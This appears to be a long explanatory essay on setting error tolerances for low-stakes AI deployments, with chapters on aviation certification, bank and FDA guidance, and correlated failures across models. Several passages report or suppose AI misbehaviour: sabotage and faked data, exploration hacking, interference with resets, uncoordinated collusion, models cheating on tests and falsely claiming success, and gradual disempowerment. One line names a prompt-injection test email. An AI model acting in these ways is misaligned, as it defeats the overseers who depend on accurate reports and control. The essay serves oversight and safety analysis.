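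A firm has to set its error limit from the role, because none of these formulas provides one. With a delay of one day, k in the invoice example is 10,000, and the bound ρk√T exceeds the cost of getting every answer wrong until the fleet has handled 100 million items, which would take 27 years. Treating each day's work as one decision tightens the bound to $400,000 over the first 100 days, but that is still $4,000 a day, twice the cost of a shared fault. The theory does identify two things to control, the cost of the worst error and the delay before correction.

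### Correction time in the invoice example

The firm in the invoice example cannot retrain its vendor's model, so it corrects faults in other ways, such as replacing an outdated price list or having the vendor restore the previous version. The number of errors that build up before the correction is the number of items per day times the error rate times the number of days the fault lasts.

| Situation | Errors per day, whole fleet | Limit of 5,000 reached |
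|---|---|---|
| Normal: 1% in all offices | 100 | Day 50 |
| Local fault: 5% in one office | 108 | Day 47 |
| Tolerated rate: 2% in all offices | 200 | Day 25 |
| Shared fault: 5% in all offices | 500 | Day 10 |

Thirty normal days produce 3,000 errors, which the firm can accept. Under a shared fault, the firm reaches its limit on day 10. The correction time is therefore part of the tolerance, and a policy of accepting 2% errors is incomplete without a time limit. The policy also has to include the query volume, because an office that doubles the queries it sends the model has half as much time to react.

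Correction time includes diagnosis and repair as well as detection. If inspectors notice a shared fault after six days, engineers take two more to trace it to a vendor update, and the vendor takes another to reverse it, the firm accumulates 4,500 errors over the nine days. Cutting a day from the time it takes to restore the old version would prevent as many errors as detecting the fault a day earlier, and it may be cheaper than more inspection.

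Ten days is also the most favourable case, because normal errors use up part of the limit before a fault begins. If the shared fault begins after 20 ordinary days, 2,000 errors have already accumulated and the firm has only six days left. The calculation assumes that a fault raises the error rate to 5%. A fault that made every answer wrong would use up the limit by the middle of the first day. The firm can accept that risk only because so many suppliers would complain that someone would notice within hours, provided somebody reads the complaints. The dangerous faults are the ones that do damage but are too small for anyone to notice for a week or two.

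The obvious basis for setting the limit is how much money the firm is willing to lose, which here is $20,000, or 5,000 errors. The firm's capacity to correct errors can be a tighter constraint. If its clerks could correct 100 replies a day on top of their other work, correcting 5,000 would take 50 days, by which time many of the corrections would be useless. The firm should then set a lower limit, even if it could afford to lose $20,000.

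### A safety case built on low stakes

Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have applied the low-stakes setting to AI research inside an AI company, although that work sounds high-stakes. Their paper sketches a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe in a given context. They consider the danger that a slightly superhuman research agent sabotages its work, for example by faking data.

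In the sketch, the agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it questions, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the datacentre. Each run would replace one or two weeks of human labour. A separate copy of the model discusses ideas with researchers but cannot run code.

People may be unable to judge such work directly, so the developers train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, breaking the disputed claim into smaller ones until a judge can settle one of them. The judge is a person or a model that imitates one, and training rewards the winner. If the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, the systems should learn to be honest.

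The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the systems to debate so well that neither could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. Systems that debate this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′ (epsilon prime).
3. Developers keep training the system while it is in use, and this stops its error rate from drifting above a somewhat higher share, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

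The fourth claim depends on Z, the smallest number of individually bad actions that would cause an unacceptable outcome. Buhl and colleagues have no good way to tell which errors the judges would miss or what those errors would do, so they treat every error as if a skilled saboteur had chosen it and ask whether the agent could make Z of them in one run.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a run consists of 1,000 actions, that ε is 1% and that sabotage takes 20 bad actions. The average run contains 10 bad actions and, if errors are independent, about 0.3% of runs contain 20 or more. But if the agent could continue its sabotage from one run to the next, two runs would be enough more than half the time. This is why the developers reset the datacentre between runs, and why Buhl and colleagues say the argument works only if the runs are isolated from each other.

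For the invoice firm, Z is 5,000 and a run is the period between corrections. The firm can calculate Z from costs it already knows. In the research case, experts have to estimate Z by thinking through possible attacks. Z may also fall during use, because the training that keeps the agent honest can make the agent more capable.

Buhl and colleagues say their argument is "not strong with current techniques". The online version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* adds that they are not confident anyone can fill the gaps. They consider one major gap to be exploration hacking, in which a model might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. Nobody yet has a reliable way to rule that out. Their second claim also needs judges whose systematic errors stay within known bounds, and they expect this to be one of the hardest requirements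 to meet.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) has since presented the debate protocol that the sketch relied on, which was then unpublished. In older protocols, a dishonest debater can hide a flaw in an argument so large that neither side can find it. To address this, the new protocol has one system break its claim into parts, while the other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each part is. An honest estimator can then beat a false argument. The protocol is useful only where tiny changes in those probabilities don't change the conclusion, but its safety doesn't depend on this condition.

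Results in practice have been less encouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play this game on reading-comprehension questions. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend, and the system arguing against it barely changed its behaviour. The larger models did not learn reliably either. Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training teaches, though they do not think they have refuted the theory. Their models were small and their debates shallow, and experiments on models that never learn the game cannot show whether honesty wins once models have learned it. Still, the first claim in the safety case is that training succeeds, and it did not succeed in these experiments.

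An invoice system does not need debate, because a clerk can usually look up the right answer. The weaknesses of the safety case still matter to the firm, because the firm's error limit depends on some of the same assumptions.

### Errors that nobody sees

The √T bound assumes that the training signal is always right. Buhl and colleagues extend it to a signal that is wrong in a share ε′ of cases:

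O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The new term grows in proportion to T, so as training continues, the average loss per decision now shrinks towards a level set by ρε′ instead of towards zero. This happens because the system cannot learn from an error that its judges mark as correct.

The same thing can happen to the invoice firm. Suppose half of its normal errors are of a kind that neither graders nor suppliers notice, such as a plausible but wrong reason for a short payment. At 50 a day across the fleet, 5,000 of these errors build up in 100 days, however many inspections the firm holds. They all count toward the limit, which applies to errors between corrections, because none of them has been corrected.

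Training can make this worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimising a system for human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves those they are least likely to catch. The paper cites cases of current models deceiving the people who check their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. According to the paper, most such behaviour is still fairly easy to catch, but may not stay so as tasks become harder to check.

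A firm that never trains a model can create the same pressure. If its staff try ten sets of instructions for the invoice assistant and keep the one that graders score highest, they select for answers that look right to graders. The usual remedy is to compare some answers with evidence that graders did not produce. For example, if the model tells a supplier that payment will arrive on the 14th, staff can later check the date against the bank statement.

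Such feedback is the main advantage of a low-criticality role. Bowkis and colleagues note that in most fields, later results expose mistakes that reviewers missed, but researchers aligning very powerful systems cannot rely on this because the first serious mistake may be catastrophic. They are less concerned about changes in the incoming work, for which they still consider continued training promising. Supplier queries allow both kinds of correction.

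However, feedback on individual answers can miss outputs that are each correct but together do harm. *Unexploitable search*, a follow-up to the safety case by AISI researchers, deals with this problem. Most tasks have many acceptable answers, and a misaligned system could choose among them to pursue its own aim. For example, a research adviser could give sound advice every time but consistently fail to mention what the researchers had overlooked.

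The proposed defence is a game that penalises a system for favouring one kind of answer. An opponent secretly picks a feature to look for, and wins if the system's answer has that feature and the opponent can produce a similar, equally good answer without it. The system does best by varying its choices. With unlimited computing power, and assuming that every bad answer has a similar good one, at least half the answers should be good. A commenter objected that the game might push a well-behaved system towards bad answers half the time, and preferred to keep the system's answers close to what a person would have written. Neither side proposed an experiment to settle the disagreement.

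This kind of harm doesn't require malice. The invoice assistant could mention the firm's early-payment discount in every reply, accurately and politely, and an inspector would pass each one. Across 10,000 replies a day, suppliers might give up far more money than the firm intended, and some might stop dealing with it. To notice the problem, the firm has to look at aggregate figures, such as the share of suppliers who took the discount before and after it introduced the model.

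### Copies that fail together

The safety case treats separate runs as independent, but separate offices may not be independent if they use copies of one model. Bowkis and colleagues explain that such copies share weights, training data and whatever biases their training rewarded. They warn that ten research papers by these copies could look like ten pieces of evidence and all rest on one mistaken assumption, and that existing forms of debate have no satisfactory way to combine evidence correlated like this.

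Correlated faults can push a fleet over its error limit without changing the average number of errors. Suppose each of the 50 invoice offices has a fault in one month out of 50. If the faults are independent, about one office is faulty in a typical month, and the fleet makes roughly 108 errors a day. If they all have the same cause, 49 months are normal and the fleet makes 500 errors a day in the other. The long-run average is the same, but only the shared fault takes the firm past 5,000 errors in ten days. A limit on accumulated errors therefore has to apply to the whole fleet. The margin it needs depends on how often deployments fail together, which the firm can only learn by measurement.

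### Slow harm from many small decisions

Christiano warned that a world of low-stakes decisions could still be dangerous. He imagined one with so many safeguards that any large change had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people there did not understand what AI was doing, it could still do great harm through a thousand steps that each looked harmless.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. As AI takes over that work, people lose much of their influence. Competition drives the process, since companies that keep close human oversight may lose to those that don't. The loss of influence could be effectively irreversible. It can happen even while each AI system does exactly what its operator asked, so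 inspectors checking individual systems would find nothing wrong.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, such as people noticing change, organising and resisting, as they have with earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and stop the process, but think they might fail because companies could use their growing economic power to shape policy and public opinion. Resistance is a form of correction, so the disagreement is largely about whether society's correction time is shorter than the time the loss takes to become permanent. Neither paper measures this, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that it is hard even to measure how much influence people have lost.

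*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with a chatbot for signs that it was undermining people's own judgement. It estimates that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, or fewer than one in 1,300. At that rate, an inspector who read 299 randomly chosen conversations would have an 80% chance of finding none. Software development, about 40% of the traffic, carried minimal risk, which is one more reason to sort by use before setting any limit.

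A firm can make sure that its departments' error limits, which may each look small, do not add up to more than the firm can bear. If twelve departments use the same model and each has a $20,000 limit, one bad update could cost the firm $240,000.

### Resets, narrow access and reversible actions

A limit on errors stays valid only while the role remains as harmless as it was when the limit was set. Resets, narrow access and reversible actions help keep the role harmless.

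Resets stop errors from building on each other. In the invoice example, a nightly reset would delete what the assistant had retained from earlier conversations and restore its instructions and data connections to a checked version. If the assistant in one office had stored a wrong payment rule and kept repeating it, the reset would remove the rule. It would not fix a bad vendor update, because the same faulty model would restart the next morning. Buhl and colleagues add that copies of one model might act in concert without exchanging messages, and that a capable system might interfere with the reset. The reset should therefore run from outside the system, on a schedule the assistant cannot change.

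Narrow access keeps ρ small and Z large. The agent in the safety case can affect the outside world only through what leaves its datacentre, unless it escapes. Restricting the invoice assistant to the records of the supplier who wrote in serves the same purpose. A cap on volume also helps. If no office could send more than 300 replies a day, a software loop that repeatedly answered the same query would stop after 300 messages instead of running all weekend. These limits hold whether an error comes from carelessness, a software fault or deliberate sabotage.

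Reversible actions limit the harm from each error, provided that the firm can find the errors later. This requires a log of which supplier received which answer, and which version of the model and its data produced it. The nightly reset must not erase this log. With it, the firm can trace every reply written during a fault and send corrections to the suppliers concerned. Without it, the firm has to write to every supplier or wait for complaints.

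Most corrections also have a deadline. A supplier who is wrongly told on the 1st that payment will arrive on the 8th may promise to pay wages on the 9th. An apology is enough if the firm corrects the date on the 3rd, but by the 10th the wages are already overdue. The longest acceptable correction time is therefore the shorter of the time it takes to reach the error limit and the time before people act on the errors in ways that a second message cannot undo. For payment dates, the second period could well be less than ten days.

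The firm must also be able to stop using the system while it waits for a repair. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to invest less in human skills once they foresee automating the work. If the invoice firm lets go of every clerk who knows how to answer suppliers, switching off a faulty model means leaving 10,000 queries a day unanswered, and managers will be tempted to keep it running. Having clerks in each office answer a few queries by hand every week would preserve the skill, but the 50 offices still could not cover the full volume by hand, so they would need a plan for which queries to answer first.

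## What to check before deployment and what to leave out

Once a firm knows how many errors are acceptable in a role, it can decide how much evidence to gather before deploying the system. Aviation, banking and medical manufacturing require less evidence about software whose failure matters little, much as 10 CFR 50.69 does for valves and pumps. They mostly drop evidence about how the software works internally. They keep what people need to notice and repair a fault later, such as a written purpose, a test against that purpose and a record of which version is running.

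### Neural networks in aircraft

Developers of civil airborne software follow a standard called DO-178C. It has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level D covers failures with minor effects and is the lowest level with any requirements, which are called objectives. More objectives apply at each higher level.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, examined which of the objectives a neural network could meet. The first obstacle was traceability. In ordinary software, a programmer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and any line back to its requirement. A network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that a training algorithm adjusts, and nobody can say which weights implement which requirement.

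The second obstacle was coverage, which has two parts. First, developers must show that their tests exercise every requirement, including the detailed ones from which programmers write code. With a network, the trained model takes the place of those detailed requirements, and nobody can read it well enough to tell what a test has exercised. Second, developers must show that the tests run every part of the code, because untested code may do something nobody intended. A network passes this check too easily because its code is a simple sequence of arithmetic operations. In an experiment that the paper cites, a single randomly chosen input covered 100% of the code. That result doesn't show whether the tests exercise the weights, where any unintended behaviour would be.

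Neither obstacle matters at Level D. DO-178C distinguishes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, from low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from. Dmitriev and colleagues have developers train the network and then give it to the programmers as a low-level requirement, an approach borrowed from a supplement on model-based development. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or source code, so the developer doesn't have to trace or cover the network. Going by the paper's tables, only nine of the 43 verification objectives apply at Level D.

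The remaining duties are ordinary ones:

- Developers write the high-level requirements in plain text and check that they are accurate and consistent.
- They test the finished program against each requirement, with normal and abnormal inputs, on the computer that will run it.
- They keep the full configuration management process, which identifies every version of the software and its data and controls changes.
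- They freeze the weights. The analysis excludes networks that go on learning in flight.

This is to some extent a trick of labelling. If the developers had filed the weights as configuration data instead, DO-178C would have required them to verify all the behaviour that results from those weights, which the researchers consider impossible. The analysis is also the researchers' own reading of the standard, and it shows that a network can comply with Level D, not that it works well. The lighter treatment is acceptable because a failure in this role has only minor effects. Still, the programmers of ordinary Level D software usually understood what they wrote, even if nobody checked the details. Nobody understands a network in that way, so the written requirements and the tests matter more.

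Verification takes much more work at the next level up. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) considers three uses for a network that reads airport signs from a camera. If the network only reports the signs to the pilots, it is at Level D, because the pilots are still looking out of the window. If it can sound a warning or apply the brakes when the aircraft is about to cross a holding line without permission, it is at Level C. If it helps to steer an aircraft that taxis by itself, it is at Level A or B.

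For the Level C version, the group built a second network with a different design. Different people wrote it, in another programming language, and trained it on images from another flight simulator. A monitor passes on a reading only if both networks report the same sign in roughly the same place. Of the 23 additional objectives the group analysed, it met 14 directly and four by testing the network instead of the final code. It justified the other five, including those that traceability and coverage had blocked, by pointing to the two-network design. The strength of that argument depends on how independent the networks are. The paper reports how closely they agree on simulated images, but not how often both misread the same sign.

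Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, propose automating part of the Level D work and scoring the result out of 100. Their case study is Air Sight, a network that identifies military and civilian vehicles for surveillance aircraft crews. It scored 90 for verification and 78.2 for development, but only 61.5 for configuration management and 52.5 for quality assurance, which includes monitoring after certification. The weighted total was 74.7, which the paper calls "moderate assurance".

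Air Sight's average score is sufficient despite a serious weakness in its monitoring, which scored 55 on a scale where anything below 60 is insufficient. Quality assurance makes up only a fifth of the total, so Air Sight would have scored 64 with none at all. The paper still concludes that Air Sight will not need full recertification during a typical service life, because periodic checks, which are part of that monitoring, will detect any drift in its performance. A firm that relies on later inspection to justify lighter testing should make adequate monitoring a condition of approval, however good the test results are.

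Air Sight also shows why a firm should be careful about borrowing a level from another field. Level D means that a failure has only minor effects on the aircraft, but Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that Air Sight's output may influence tactical decisions. A crew that mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one could do irreversible harm to people on the ground, so this is not a low-criticality role when judged by severity and reversibility.

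SAE International and EUROCAE have been working together on a standard specifically for machine learning since 2019, and it is still in draft. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, the first issue will cover only supervised models that stop learning before deployment, at Level C or below, with objectives that depend on the effect on safety. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026. Reinforcement learning, which developers use in training most chat assistants, is deferred to a second issue.

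### Immaterial models in banks

American bank supervisors classify models by how much depends on them. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, to replace guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the guidance, a model's "materiality" depends on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, which the bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio concerned. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and a model that helps to satisfy regulators or manage financial risk ranks above one that does neither.

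Materiality is separate from a model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and number of assumptions. A very complex model can be immaterial if hardly anything depends on it. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to identify it, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material. Other models usually need validation before first use, including a review of the design and a comparison of the model's output with actual outcomes.

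The duty to identify immaterial models matters because SR 26-2 also describes assessing risk in aggregate, since several models may rely on the same data, assumptions or methods and go wrong together. Forty immaterial models that use one vendor's data might add up to a material risk, and a bank can only discover this if someone has listed all forty. A firm that stops testing a minor component should therefore still keep it on the list.

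A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must choose suitable controls for them under their own risk management, so a bank cannot cite SR 26-2 as permission for light checks on a language model that answers suppliers. Supervisors also could not criticise the bank for departing from the guidance, because it is not enforceable, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

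Materiality is easy to apply to a language model because it depends on the model's use, not its technology. Monitoring is harder to transfer. A bank learns whether a loan default prediction was right when the borrower pays or fails to pay, but it may not find out whether a reply to a supplier was right unless somebody reads it. The guidance on vendor products fits language models better. Under that guidance, a bank should monitor the model's results even if the vendor withholds its code and data.

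### Software in factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives more detail about light testing in *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), its final guidance for makers of medical devices. The guidance covers the software they use in production and quality control, including AI tools, but not the software inside a device. The manufacturer assesses each function and classes it as "high process risk" if a failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety.

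The FDA illustrates the distinction with software that orders materials and has them delivered to the production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, that person should catch a wrong delivery, and the risk is not high. If the software also does the checking, the risk is high.

For functions without a high process risk, the manufacturer can use unscripted tests, in which testers follow no written steps. They may act out typical situations, try to provoke failures they have seen elsewhere, or explore the system. For some lower-risk functions, the vendor's development and validation work may be enough evidence.

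Testing without a script should still produce a record of the intended use, the result of the risk analysis, what the testers did, what went wrong, whether the software is acceptable, and who tested it and when. The FDA's sample record, for a spreadsheet that graphs manufacturing defects, takes up less than a page. The tester typed text into a field meant for numbers, and the row showed an error. The manufacturer added a rule that accepts only numbers, repeated the test and approved the spreadsheet. The record gives the version tested, 1.2, so anyone who finds a fault in version 1.3 knows that the test did not cover that version.

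Unscripted testing works better for spreadsheets than for language models. A formula that gives the right result once will give it again for the same numbers, but a language model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Unscripted testing is good for finding out what kinds of mistake a model makes, but it can't show how often it makes them. To estimate the frequency, the firm also needs a random sample of realistic work.

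The FDA's validation requirement generally does not apply to email and accounting software, so even a device manufacturer could probably use the invoice assistant without validating it for the FDA. That only means the assistant is unlikely to affect the safety of a device. The manufacturer would still have to decide how many wrong payment dates it can tolerate.

In July 2025, European regulators published a draft of Annex 22 to the EU guide on good manufacturing practice (GMP). It proposes rules for AI in drug manufacture that depend partly on the type of model. According to the European Medicines Agency's page *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop*, the draft said that manufacturers should not use large language models or other probabilistic models in critical applications. *Inside the EudraLex Annex 22*, a guide from the consultancy QbD Group, explains that critical applications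 are those with a direct impact on product quality, data integrity or patient safety. In the consultancy's interpretation, the draft annex's requirements don't apply to non-critical uses.

Annex 22 is not final. The EMA's *Summary notes* (2026) from a February meeting report about 1,300 public comments and an expected publication date at the end of the year. In August, when the text was still a draft, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) suggested that the ban might not survive. In an interview with Cell & Gene (2026), the EMA's Cuddy said that the drafting group would consider judging a model by its impact on the product instead of by whether it is deterministic.

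Using a deterministic model would be an improvement. It gives the same output for the same input, which makes tests repeatable but doesn't make the output correct. If it misreads a label, it will misread that label every time. For non-critical work, switching to a deterministic model might make little difference, since the draft's ban applies only to critical uses.

### A minimum file for the invoice assistant

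The firm in the invoice example, whose figures are invented, can combine these practices in a one- or two-page file. The same file can serve all 50 offices, with a line for each local difference, such as a price list.

| Entry | What the firm records |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers suppliers' questions about payment of their own invoices. Excludes contract disputes, changes to bank details and judgements about suppliers. |
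| Permissions | Reads the payment records of the supplier who wrote, and replies to that supplier. Cannot release money or edit records. |
| Version | The vendor's model and version, the firm's instructions to it and its data sources, with the date of every change. |
| Acceptance test | The test queries, the correct answers, the results, any repairs, and who tested it and when. |
| Owner | A named manager who can switch the assistant off, and a deputy. |
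| Log | Every query and reply, the records the model read and the version that answered. |
| Error limits | 2% tolerated, and at most 5,000 errors across the fleet between corrections. |
| End of low-criticality status | The events that require a new classification. |

The assistant's purpose should be specific enough to test. A tester can check an answer against "States the payment date shown in the supplier's record" by looking up the record, but "Helps with supplier correspondence" is too vague for anyone to say whether a given answer is wrong. Other requirements might be that the assistant never quotes another supplier's prices, and that it passes any mention of fraud to a clerk.

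The acceptance test then needs queries for each requirement. Dmitriev and colleagues labelled each of their runway sign images with the conditions it represented, counted the labels, and found 228 images in fair weather but only 48 in snow. The firm could label its test queries the same way and might find dozens about late payments and none about credit notes. It should include some abnormal inputs, such as an empty message, an unreadable attachment and an email that tells the assistant to ignore its instructions. Clerks who have answered suppliers for years can best suggest these. To estimate the error rate, the firm also needs a random sample of real queries, whose size depends on the rate it wants to rule out.

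The owner needs the authority to switch the assistant off without calling a meeting. If a shared fault causes 500 errors a day, it would cause 3,500 of the 5,000 errors allowed during a week spent looking for someone with that authority.

The conditions that end the low classification should be events that somebody will notice. The firm could list these:

- The assistant gains access to more records, or permission to change any.
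- A department starts using its replies as evidence in disputes, or to decide which suppliers to keep.
- Suppliers lose the separate telephone number for reporting fraud.
- The volume of queries grows beyond what the correction time allows.

The last condition can be stated as a number. If the firm takes nine days to find and repair a shared fault that makes 5% of the answers wrong, it stays within 5,000 errors only if the fleet handles no more than about 11,100 queries a day. The fleet already handles 10,000, so growth of more than about 11% would call for a faster correction or a new classification. The owner has to arrange to be told about the other conditions. For example, the IT department could require the owner's approval before changing the assistant's access.

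The file leaves out an explanation of how the model reaches its answers, a review of its training data, and independent validation of its design. These would take a lot of work, and most would not help a clerk notice a wrong payment date or correct it sooner.

### Dropping the log or the version history

The case for lighter testing depends on people finding and repairing faults later, which they often can't do without records. A firm that has cut its tests therefore still needs to keep records, even if the work is trivial and the records look like bureaucracy.

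Without a log, inspectors have nothing to sample. They could review the replies that suppliers complain about, but they couldn't calculate an error rate from those and would miss the mistakes that suppliers didn't notice. In the Air Sight case, monitoring after certification showed that the system was encountering vehicles and conditions missing from its training data, which tests on the original data could not have shown.

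A log that keeps only the text of the replies is not much better for repairs. Suppose a shared fault lasts nine days, during which the fleet sends 90,000 replies, and affects only those based on one field in the payment records, about 600 a day. If the log shows which records and fields the model read, clerks can check just the 5,400 replies at risk, for $10,800. The fault has added 3,600 errors, which would cost $14,400 if left uncorrected, so the check is worthwhile. If the clerks can't tell which replies used the field, they would have to check all 90,000 for $180,000, and it would make sense for the firm to leave the errors uncorrected.

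The main problem with having no version history is that faults take longer to fix. Suppose that in one week the vendor updates the model, someone in the firm rewrites the instructions, and an engineer connects a new data source. Errors rise, and inspectors notice after six days. With a dated list of changes, engineers might find the cause in two days and reverse it in one, for a total of 4,500 errors. Without one, they may have to undo the changes one at a time, taking a day to reverse each and two more to see whether the errors stop. If the third change they undo is the cause, the fault lasts 13 days and produces 6,500 errors, well over the limit. Even this estimate depends on someone having kept the old instructions and being able to restore them.

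Test results also become hard to interpret. An acceptance test applies only to the version tested, and an inspection covers only the versions that produced the sampled replies. If an update raises the error rate from 1% to 5% and half the sample predates it, the inspector will see an average of 3% and underestimate the fault.

With a hosted model, the firm may not control the version. The Level D analysis assumes frozen weights, but a vendor can change a model without changing its name. If the vendor offers fixed, dated versions, the firm should use one and record which. Otherwise, it can send the stored test queries to the model at regular intervals and record the dated results. If the answers change suddenly with no change on the firm's side, this suggests that the vendor has altered something. All 50 offices will then be running the altered model, and if their logs share a format, the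 firm can compare them to see whether errors have risen in one office or in all.

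## How often different deployments fail together

Many deployments can fail together for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. First, they may share a vendor. In the invoice example, whose figures are invented, a bad vendor update would reach all 50 offices at once. Second, if half the offices switched to another vendor, the two models might still make the same mistakes, because AI companies train on much the same text with similar methods. Third, some queries are hard for any system. When a new tax rule takes effect, suppliers ask every office about it in the same week, and any model that knows only the old rule will answer wrongly.

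### Hard inputs and independently written programs

Engineers studied hard inputs long before language models existed, through N-version programming. In this method, which Butler and Finelli considered, separately written versions of a program vote. Its benefit depends on the versions failing independently. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using a pair of separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways was using a pair to control signals around Gothenburg.

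In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for an anti-missile system that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a common set would have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared their output with that of a 28th program they had good reason to trust. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results differed from the trusted program's.

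Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. Yet in some cases eight programs failed at once, which would practically never happen by chance at such low failure rates. Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, in a passage that Ganssle, a writer on embedded software, quotes on his blog. When asked in a questionnaire which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave strikingly similar answers, which hints at why their programs failed together.

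Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misstating what the experiment had done. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the versions did not fail independently on this particular problem.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five coding tools, and asked each for a version in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random cases, 27 of these 48 programs never failed, but two or more of the others failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

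Most of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 launch conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so those programs wrongly reported that the points did not fit. The paper's counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. These included programs in all three languages.

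When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. They call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. But a single bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for more than half of the 387. Without that program, voting cuts the average from about 173 to about 123. Voting removes mistakes that only one program in a group makes, so it doesn't help when two of the three get the same case wrong.

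The replication uses the original problem, so it does not show that the result holds for other kinds of work. But there is a general reason to expect that it does. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which each input has its own difficulty. If the same inputs are difficult for two systems, the systems will fail together more often than you would expect from their average error rates, even if neither influences the other.

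Models that find the same queries hard can fail together much more often than their overall error rates suggest. Suppose that 2% of supplier queries concern credit notes, and that every model gets 30% of those wrong but only about 0.4% of the rest. Each model's overall error rate is then about 1%. If two models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on about one query in 10,000. Here both are wrong on about 18 in 10,000, almost all of them about credit notes.

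Language models find some of the same inputs difficult. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in its sample got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000 in a test called MMLU-Pro. Each of these questions had nine wrong options, and if the models had picked among them at random, about 23% would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. The answer key may be wrong for some of the 160, in which case the models agreed because they were right. The models are also two years old, and newer ones will have solved some of the rest.

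### Different models with the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest measurement of shared errors. For every pair of models on two public leaderboards, it calculates how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
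|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

When both models in a pair were wrong, some pairs almost always gave the same answer. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often both models are wrong at the same time, which is what a firm's losses depend on. Whether the models give the same wrong answer matters when a firm compares their answers to catch errors, because the comparison misses any error they share. The chance baseline also makes the finding look stronger than it is, because it treats all wrong options as equally tempting. Test writers usually include a plausible wrong answer, and two independent test-takers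 might well both choose it.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) deal with the second problem by estimating how tempting each question's wrong answers are. For every pair among 38 models, they calculate a baseline from the answers of the other 36. They then score the pair's shared errors on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Across ten benchmarks, typical averages were around 0.14. The correlation therefore remains under this stricter test, but it looks much weaker than "60% of the time" suggests.

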